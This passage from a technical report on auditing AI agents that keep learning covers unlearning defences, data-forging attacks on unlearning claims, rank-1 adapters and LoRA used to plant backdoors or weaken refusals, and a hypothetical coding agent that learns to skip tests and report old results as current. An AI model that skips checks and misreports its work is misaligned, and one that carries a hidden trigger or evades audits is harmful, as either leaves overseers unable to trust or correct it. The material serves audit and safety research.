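The defence that Li and colleagues tested is called Update-Matched Unlearning. It rehearses relearning in advance:

1. Start from a model that has already been through unlearning, with weights $\theta_0$, and add a trainable adapter $E$.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the protected model on the removed answers and record the weight change, $\Delta$.
3. Apply $\Delta$ both to the protected model and to a frozen copy of the original unlearned model.
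4. Train $E$ so that the protected model still suppresses the removed answers after the change, and otherwise matches the frozen copy.

The training objective is

$$L(E) = L_F(\theta_0 + E + \Delta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0 + \Delta} \parallel p_{\theta_0 + E + \Delta}\big)$$

$L_F$ is the loss that the original unlearning method used on the removed material. The second term compares probabilities on the material to be kept, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Using $\theta_0 + \Delta$ as the reference is important because, with $\theta_0$, the penalty would also fall on useful changes that any further training makes, and the model would learn to resist learning in general.

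An experiment with a Llama model confirmed the difference. Both references kept recovery low, with scores of 23.9 for the old one and 25.0 for the updated one, against 45.4 without the defence. When the researchers then trained the models to classify news articles, accuracy reached 78.9% with the old reference, 82.0% without the defence and 85.2% with the updated reference. The model before unlearning reached 86.7%. The researchers had chosen which version to keep using short news classification trials, which favours the defence on that task, but the defended model also outperformed the undefended one on three other new tasks.

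Distillation offers a different kind of protection, in which the company would train a new student model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. If the unwanted behaviour never occurs in those outputs, the student gets no direct example of it and does not inherit the weights that may still store the behaviour. The student should have a different starting point from the teacher, because the number-list experiments showed that a copy of the same model can absorb a trait from unrelated text. That makes distillation a lot of work, since the student has to learn every other skill from the teacher's outputs, and it loses any skill that the chosen training text does not bring out. For one fault in one night's update, retraining from version 20 would be far less work.

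### Unlearning in an agent that keeps learning

None of these experiments removed a habit from an agent and then let it train every night on its own records. The closest is a single run by Li and colleagues, who trained the unlearned Llama models on news classification for 891 steps and tracked the score on the removed questions. The score rose from 19.3 to 22.2 after gradient difference alone, and from 18.5 to 19.3 with the defence. The rise was small, and news articles are unrelated to the removed questions. But comparing each version only with the previous night's misses small changes that continue in one direction, and the experiment covers one round of training, while the coding agent has 30 a month.

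The agent's own records could speed up the drift. Suppose that after approximate unlearning, the agent's rate of skipping the tests on this customer's tasks is 2 percentage points higher than a retrained version's. Those sessions enter the next night's training data. If each update increased the excess by a fifth, it would reach about 12 points after ten nights (2 × 1.2¹⁰). The growth rate is invented, but any rate above zero would undo the unlearning in time. Retraining from version 20 starts without that excess, provided the company has also dealt with the descendants.

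*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that operators who control their own training could reapply the unlearning update after each round of fine-tuning, a remedy that takes little compute. A company that fine-tunes nightly would store the update as a weight difference and add it each night. However, the update was computed for one version of the model, and it may fit less well as the weights move away from that version.

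The company can take three precautions whichever method it uses. It can keep the removed record's ID on a list that the training software checks, so that a backup does not bring the record back. It can screen new records for the removed habit before each update. And it can give every new version the same ten tasks that mention the customer and compare the results with those of the version retrained without the record. Ten tasks would reveal a full relapse, but detecting a partial one, such as a rise from 10% to 20%, would take about 200 runs of each version.

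## Which properties make an update auditable

The company can repeat night 21's update without the bad record only because it kept version 20, the 400 session records, their order and the random seeds. If it had kept only the current weights, no later test could recover the rest. Much of what an auditor can find out therefore depends on what the operator kept before anyone suspected a fault.

An update is auditable if an independent party can answer three questions about it with known error rates:

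1. What changed in the agent's behaviour?
2. Which records, rewards or settings caused the change?
3. Can the operator undo it, and what else would the agent lose?

"Independent" means the auditor does not have to trust the operator's answers. For the first question, the error rates are the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a change of a stated size on a stated set of tasks. For example, comparing 97 runs each of versions 0 and 30 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a fall from 90% to 75%. For the second question, an auditor can plant faults in copies of the agent and count how often the method identifies the wrong records. For the third, the auditor can repair those copies and count how many have their faults return.

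Errors at each stage reduce the final success rate. If an audit detects 80% of faults, correctly traces 90% of those it detects and undoes 95% of those it traces, it undoes 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 68% of all faults.

An update can be auditable for one kind of change and not for another. The company can measure a 15-point fall in how often the agent runs tests with a few hundred runs, but it has little chance of finding a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 sessions. An auditable update can also be harmful, such as one that teaches the agent to delete failing tests, even if an auditor can explain it completely.

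Seven properties would help an auditor: separate versions, a written brief, bounded size, separability from the other weights, repeatability, a complete record, and access. No single one is enough to make an update auditable.

### Separate versions and a written brief

An auditor can measure an update's effect only if the model's old and new versions both still exist and stay fixed during the test. The coding agent meets this condition because it trains at night and its weights stay fixed all day. If its weights changed after every session, a long test would begin on one model and end on another.

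Storing every version is practical for the coding agent, whose adapters take up 52 megabytes a night. Letta, a company that sells agents with text memory, argues in *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) that modern models are too large to store a copy for each update. Storage is an obstacle for an operator that retrains all the weights of a large model every few hours.

A version label can also leave out part of what determines behaviour. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose certified identity is a hash of seven configuration fields. The robot's lessons are in a separate table that the hash does not cover, so the certificate stays the same while the robot learns. Qin and colleagues designed it this way, and they acknowledge that the robot's behaviour can drift over the years. An auditor who compared only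 the hashes would miss this drift, so the label has to cover the weights, text memory, instructions and tools together.

A brief stating what the operator intended helps an auditor, who cannot tell this from the weights or the agent's behaviour. The brief needs to be dated before the training run, because otherwise the operator could describe any result as the plan.

But operators train agents on experience partly because they do not know in advance what there is to learn. A narrow brief would count every useful discovery as a violation, and a broad one would permit almost anything. Operators can avoid this by writing limits as well as goals into the brief. For example, the agent could be allowed to learn anything from the day's work as long as it runs the tests before at least 88% of its reports. Without such a limit, a brief whose only goal is "faster completion of routine tasks" can even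 authorise skipping the tests.

### Does a small weight change mean a small change in behaviour?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the 2026 LessWrong forum series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, classifies an agent's updates by whether they are bounded and whether they are legible. Updates are unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. They are legible if people can read what the agent learned, and inscrutable if they cannot. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and they are independent. For example, a text memory that grows without limit is legible but unbounded, while a size-capped adapter that the company retrains from version 0 each night is bounded but inscrutable.

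A bound on how far an agent can move from an audited version might keep the audit valid for longer. If an auditor approved version 0 and every version within a certain distance of it behaves almost the same way, the approval covers those versions too, and nobody has to repeat the audit until the agent crosses the limit. Whether versions within the limit do behave almost the same way depends on how the operator measures distance.

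Distance between weights is easy to compute, but it gives a poor guarantee. For one input and a small enough weight change $\Delta W$, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, its logits, move by at most

$$\delta = K\,\|\Delta W\|$$

where $\|\Delta W\|$ is the size of the change and $K$ measures how strongly the network can amplify it. The trouble is the size of $K$. If each of 30 layers can stretch a disturbance by half, the amplification is 1.5³⁰, or about 192,000, and a disturbance of 0.00001 could grow to 1.9. Most inputs will come nowhere near this worst case, but a guarantee has to cover it.

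Even if the company could show that no logit moves by more than $\delta$, this would only limit the total variation distance between the two versions' choices of the next token to at most $\delta/2$. For $\delta$ = 0.01, that is half a percentage point per token. Over a session of $T$ tokens, the bound is $T\delta/2$, which reaches 100% after 200 tokens and then no longer limits how much the two versions can differ.

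A small update can also concentrate its whole effect on a narrow set of inputs. A rank-1 weight difference responds to a single direction in the input. If that direction matches the activations for one customer's name, the agent could behave quite differently for that customer even though the update is tiny by any overall measure. In similar experiments, Goel and colleagues used rank-1 adapters, the narrowest possible, to plant thousands of hidden topics that only a secret code brought out.

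A small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. The company could get that guarantee by limiting the outputs instead. Its software would run version 0 alongside the current version and keep each of the current version's logits within 0.5 of version 0's. If running the tests depended on a single token to which version 0 gave a probability of 90%, the current version's probability for that token could not fall below about 77%.

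This would double the computation required and block useful learning. If version 0 gives the new logging library's name a probability of 0.1% where it belongs, the same cap would keep that probability from rising above 0.27%, so the agent could not learn the one thing the brief asked for. A cap loose enough to allow that lesson would also allow many faults.

A limit on measured behaviour remains practical, such as a cap on the distance $C_S$ from version 0 on a fixed set of tasks, but it holds only for tasks like those in the set. The size of the weight difference is still worth recording, because an unusually large difference may be the first sign that something went wrong in the night's training.

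### Separability from the rest of the weights

Keeping an adapter in its own file makes exact removal possible, as long as no later training builds on it. It also helps with the first question, because the auditor can isolate what the adapter does by running the same task with it on and off.

Separate adapters learn less from each other, as the earlier calculation with one adapter per customer showed. They can also interact. Suppose one adapter teaches the coding agent to accept stored test results when the code has not changed, and another teaches it to reuse a stored summary of which files have changed. Each works well alone, but with both switched on, the agent may read an old summary, conclude that nothing has changed and report last week's test results as current. An auditor who examined each adapter separately would approve both. With 50 adapters that can run together, there are 1,225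 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to test.

### Different data, same weights

Repeatability helps an auditor answer the second question, because leaving a record out is a fair test only if the rest of the rerun stays the same. The cause of a fault must be something that went into training, so a complete log of what went in must contain it.

Repeating a run exactly shows the result for only one random seed. A training example that produces a fault with one seed might have no effect with another, and an operator who wants to prevent the fault in future needs to know about both cases. Even a complete record of the training data may not reveal what the model learned. In the experiments on subliminal learning, all the training examples were on file, and each was a harmless list of numbers.

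The auditor also has to know whether the record is true, and the weights cannot settle this. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that two training sets with no example in common can lead to the same weights, to within any nonzero tolerance a checker allows.

A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues call replacing one such batch with another "forging". They prove that for batches drawn from the same source, the probability that one training set can be used to imitate every training step of another approaches 1 as the batches grow. In a test with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they replaced batches of 1,000 images with others that left out a chosen image. The resulting weights differed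 from the originals by about one part in a million.

Suppose a customer asks the company to remove a record from night 21. That night's 400 records were split into 25 training steps of 16 records each, so the customer's record was used in only one step. A dishonest company could leave version 21 as it is, find 16 other records that produce nearly the same step, and present a log that omits the customer's record. The weights would be consistent with both this log and the real one.

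Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim to have unlearned something can only be a claim about the procedure, and is worth believing only if an outsider can check that the operator followed it. Similarly, they argue that nobody can attribute a fault to particular records from the weights alone, without assumptions about how the training took place.

### How hard forging is in practice

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) later disputed how much of a threat this is. They argue that a checker should allow only for the rounding differences that occur when somebody repeats an honest training step. They measured these differences for three kinds of network, including transformers, the kind behind language models. Known forging methods left larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude, so a careful checker would catch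 them. They also suspect, but have not proved, that finding valid examples for an exact forgery is computationally infeasible even for simple models.

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same training step. A checker can test these conditions on a stored version of the model, and every version sampled in the paper's experiments met them.

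A third reply concerns how rare forged examples are. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, consider all the data points that would imitate a given gradient to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Under some assumptions about the model, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values that describe a data point and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 20, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the bound ten billion times smaller. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would have to use untypical data, which a statistical test on the batches could expose.

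Rarity is weaker protection than it sounds, because a forger searches for suitable examples rather than picking them at random. The argument also depends on the forged data looking odd. It treats data as points in a continuous space, so it does not apply directly to the coding agent, whose session records are text.

All three replies rely on the checker having the training log, with the stored weights and data for each step. None of them shows that someone with only the finished weights could tell what they were trained on. Thudi and colleagues' result still holds for that case, which matters most to customers and regulators, who usually have even less than the weights.

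Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computation, in which the operator proves how it carried out the training. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to unlearning and adds defences against two published forging methods. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that nobody can generally audit a comparison with a retrained model, because the retrained model is unknown. It instead proposes a statistical test of whether the model's outputs still depend on the removed information. A customer can use such a test to learn whether the information still has an effect, which may matter more to them than whether the company once used it.

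The coding agent's company can guard against forging with less work, because forging requires the freedom to choose batches after the event. Every evening, before training starts, the company can send an outside auditor the hash of the ordered list of records. If it later has to remove a record, it leaves that record's place empty, as in Abdullah X's method. The auditor then repeats the run on the same type of machine and accepts only an exact match, so the company can't choose a different batch to imitate the missing record. The company could still leave records off the original list, so the software that logs the sessions needs to be outside its training team's control.

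### Access for the auditor

Error rates mean little if the operator picks the tests, so an auditor has to be able to run both versions on tasks it chooses, compare their weights, read the session records and order a rerun. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that one visit is not enough for a system that keeps learning, and that auditors would need continuing access to its training data, current weights and update process.

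Operators have good reasons to resist giving auditors the session records and weights. The records contain customers' code and perhaps their passwords, and each additional person with access to the weights makes a leak more likely. The auditor could work on the company's machines and take away only results, but it should then compare hashes to confirm that it is testing the version the engineers use.

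An auditor with full access can still do a poor audit if they lack time. After 90 nights, the coding agent has trained on 36,000 session records. Reading them at one minute each would take 600 hours.

### Keeping lessons as readable text

Several of these problems disappear if the agent's lessons never enter the weights. Letta gives three advantages of text memory. People can read and correct what the agent has learned. They can compare two versions of the memory, delete an entry or restore an earlier version. They can also move the lessons to a new model, whereas lessons trained into a model's weights are lost when the operator replaces that model.

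Qin and colleagues take the idea further by removing the language model from learning. Their robot logs every attempt at a task, and a fixed program turns the log into a table of facts. If the robot drops a glass three times with a grip of 15 newtons and holds it twelve times with 25, the program writes a row that recommends 25 newtons and includes the number of attempts, a confidence value and a pointer to the log. Running the program again on the same log gives the same table, byte for byte. An auditor can therefore come close to answering the second question from the design alone.

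The evidence that the table is useful is thin. In a simulation with 1,000 grasping decisions, a robot with the table failed an average of 110 times, compared with 498 for a robot without it. The robot with the table failed less often mainly because it refused to grasp an object that it usually dropped. It attempted only 544 grasps and succeeded about 435 times, compared with about 503 for the robot without the table.

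The program can only count and average values already stored in the log's fields. It could record that one customer's users thanked the coding agent after 9 of 10 reports without tests, but not why a certain part of the code breaks so often. Qin and colleagues considered having a language model write such lessons but postponed this because two runs over the same log might produce different facts. The program also treats every log entry as true, so anyone who can insert false entries can change what the robot learns.

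Text is imperfect evidence of what an agent learned, too. A reviewer can easily read the note "this customer prefers short reports", but its effect depends on how the model interprets it, and the reviewer may not guess that the agent will skip the tests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that months of accumulated memory would be hard to reproduce in a pre-release test, since each entry builds on earlier ones. Text files are also easy to copy, so an agent that wanted to pass on its habits could do so without stealing any weights.

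The case for changing weights is that some skills may not fit into notes. The same post quotes Steven Byrnes, who imagines an AI that invents whole new fields without human help, then further fields that build on those. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this, but argues that if they can, their weights will have to change continually. He thinks a model would fail if it had to hold centuries of unfamiliar ideas in its context, with nothing related in its training. That extreme case is very different from fixing bugs in one company's code.

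*Prosaic Continual Learning*, another forum post, argues the opposite, that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In the earlier experiments with OpenClaw-RL and the Minecraft agent, weight updates did at most modestly better than stored text, though the Minecraft agent used far fewer tokens with them. The choice may ultimately depend on compute. Even Letta expects operators to distil text memories into weights eventually, because long contexts take a lot of compute to process.

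Splitting updates between text and weights is therefore more realistic than banning weight updates. The introduction to the LessWrong series, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, warns that agents limited to text might lose out to more capable rivals, and suggests developing ways to make safety-critical updates in text. The coding agent's company could keep the rule about running tests, and everything the agent has learned about particular customers, in files that people review. It would use weight updates for things like fluency with the company's programming style. It would still have to test whether the agent follows the written rule, since a later update could teach the agent to ignore it.

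### Four proposals from Oxford

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post suggests four responses to systems that learn in use: drift bounds, update logs, a separation between stable and changeable parts, and continuous certification. It adds that none of them is fully developed.

A drift bound requires a system to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and triggers a new evaluation if it does not. For the reasons above, the distance should be behavioural. The rule also needs a fixed floor. If the coding agent loses half a point a night and the limit is 2 points, version 5 triggers a new evaluation at 87.5%. If the auditor approves that version and makes it the new reference, version 10 triggers the next evaluation at 85%. By the sixth evaluation the agent is at 75%, though each one covered a drop of 2.5 points.

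Update logs are the proposal closest to being used, because the tools for hashing, signing and replaying training already exist. They are mainly for explaining faults after somebody has noticed them, so a regulator that required only logs would learn mostly about past failures.

The third proposal would put safety behaviour in parts of the model that never change and let other parts learn. Keeping those weights fixed doesn't guarantee that the behaviour stays the same, because a model's output depends on all its parts together. LoRA, for example, leaves every original weight untouched, yet researchers have used it to add backdoors and to weaken refusals. The fixed part would need final control over the output, for instance as a separate program that rejects any report without a test log. That works for rules simple enough for a program to check.

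The post also suggests that auditors may one day be able to monitor the internal mechanisms of safe behaviour. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 features make a model refuse harmful requests, an operator could check them after every update. This would be quicker than trying thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before behaviour changed. The post acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed model and that mature tools for following features through training do not exist. The check could also miss damage if the original features stayed intact but the model learned a new one that overrode them.

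Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring by the regulator. One easily adopted part of the idea is to give each evaluation an expiry date. If the agent has a margin of 2 points and never loses more than half a point a night, its certificate is valid for four nights. This calculation fails for a sudden fault such as the one on night 21, so every new version also has to be tested. The operator would also have to keep the regulator's test sessions out of the training data.

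### What each method can answer

The table compares the four main methods. "Unlearning" here includes rollback and retraining.

| Method | What it can answer | Access it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Whether a behaviour that somebody thought to test has changed, and by how much | Both versions in working order, with the same tools and text memory | The trigger is rare, the agent recognises the test, or test cases leak into training |
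| Weight reading | What the update may have taught, including things nobody thought to test | The weights of both versions, and for the better methods the ability to run them | The habit has no distinctive word, or ordinary data dilute it; the condition that sets it off stays hidden |
| Provenance records | Which data and settings could have caused a change and, with reruns, which did | Session records, code, seeds and matching hardware, with hashes held by an outsider | The operator omits something before signing, deletes records, or has records that look harmless |
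| Unlearning | Whether the operator can undo a change, and what else the agent loses | For an exact result, a stored earlier version and clean records; for an approximate one, the weights and examples of the fault | The fault returns through later records or memories, or the method only suppresses it and damages other skills |

Combining two auditing methods helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of faults and weight reading misses 50%. If the misses were independent, the two methods together would miss 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%. But a faint habit with a rare trigger is hard for either method to detect, and if weight reading misses every fault that the tests miss, the combined rate is still 20%. To measure the actual rate, an auditor has to plant the kinds of faults it is concerned about in copies of the agent and apply both methods to each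 copy.
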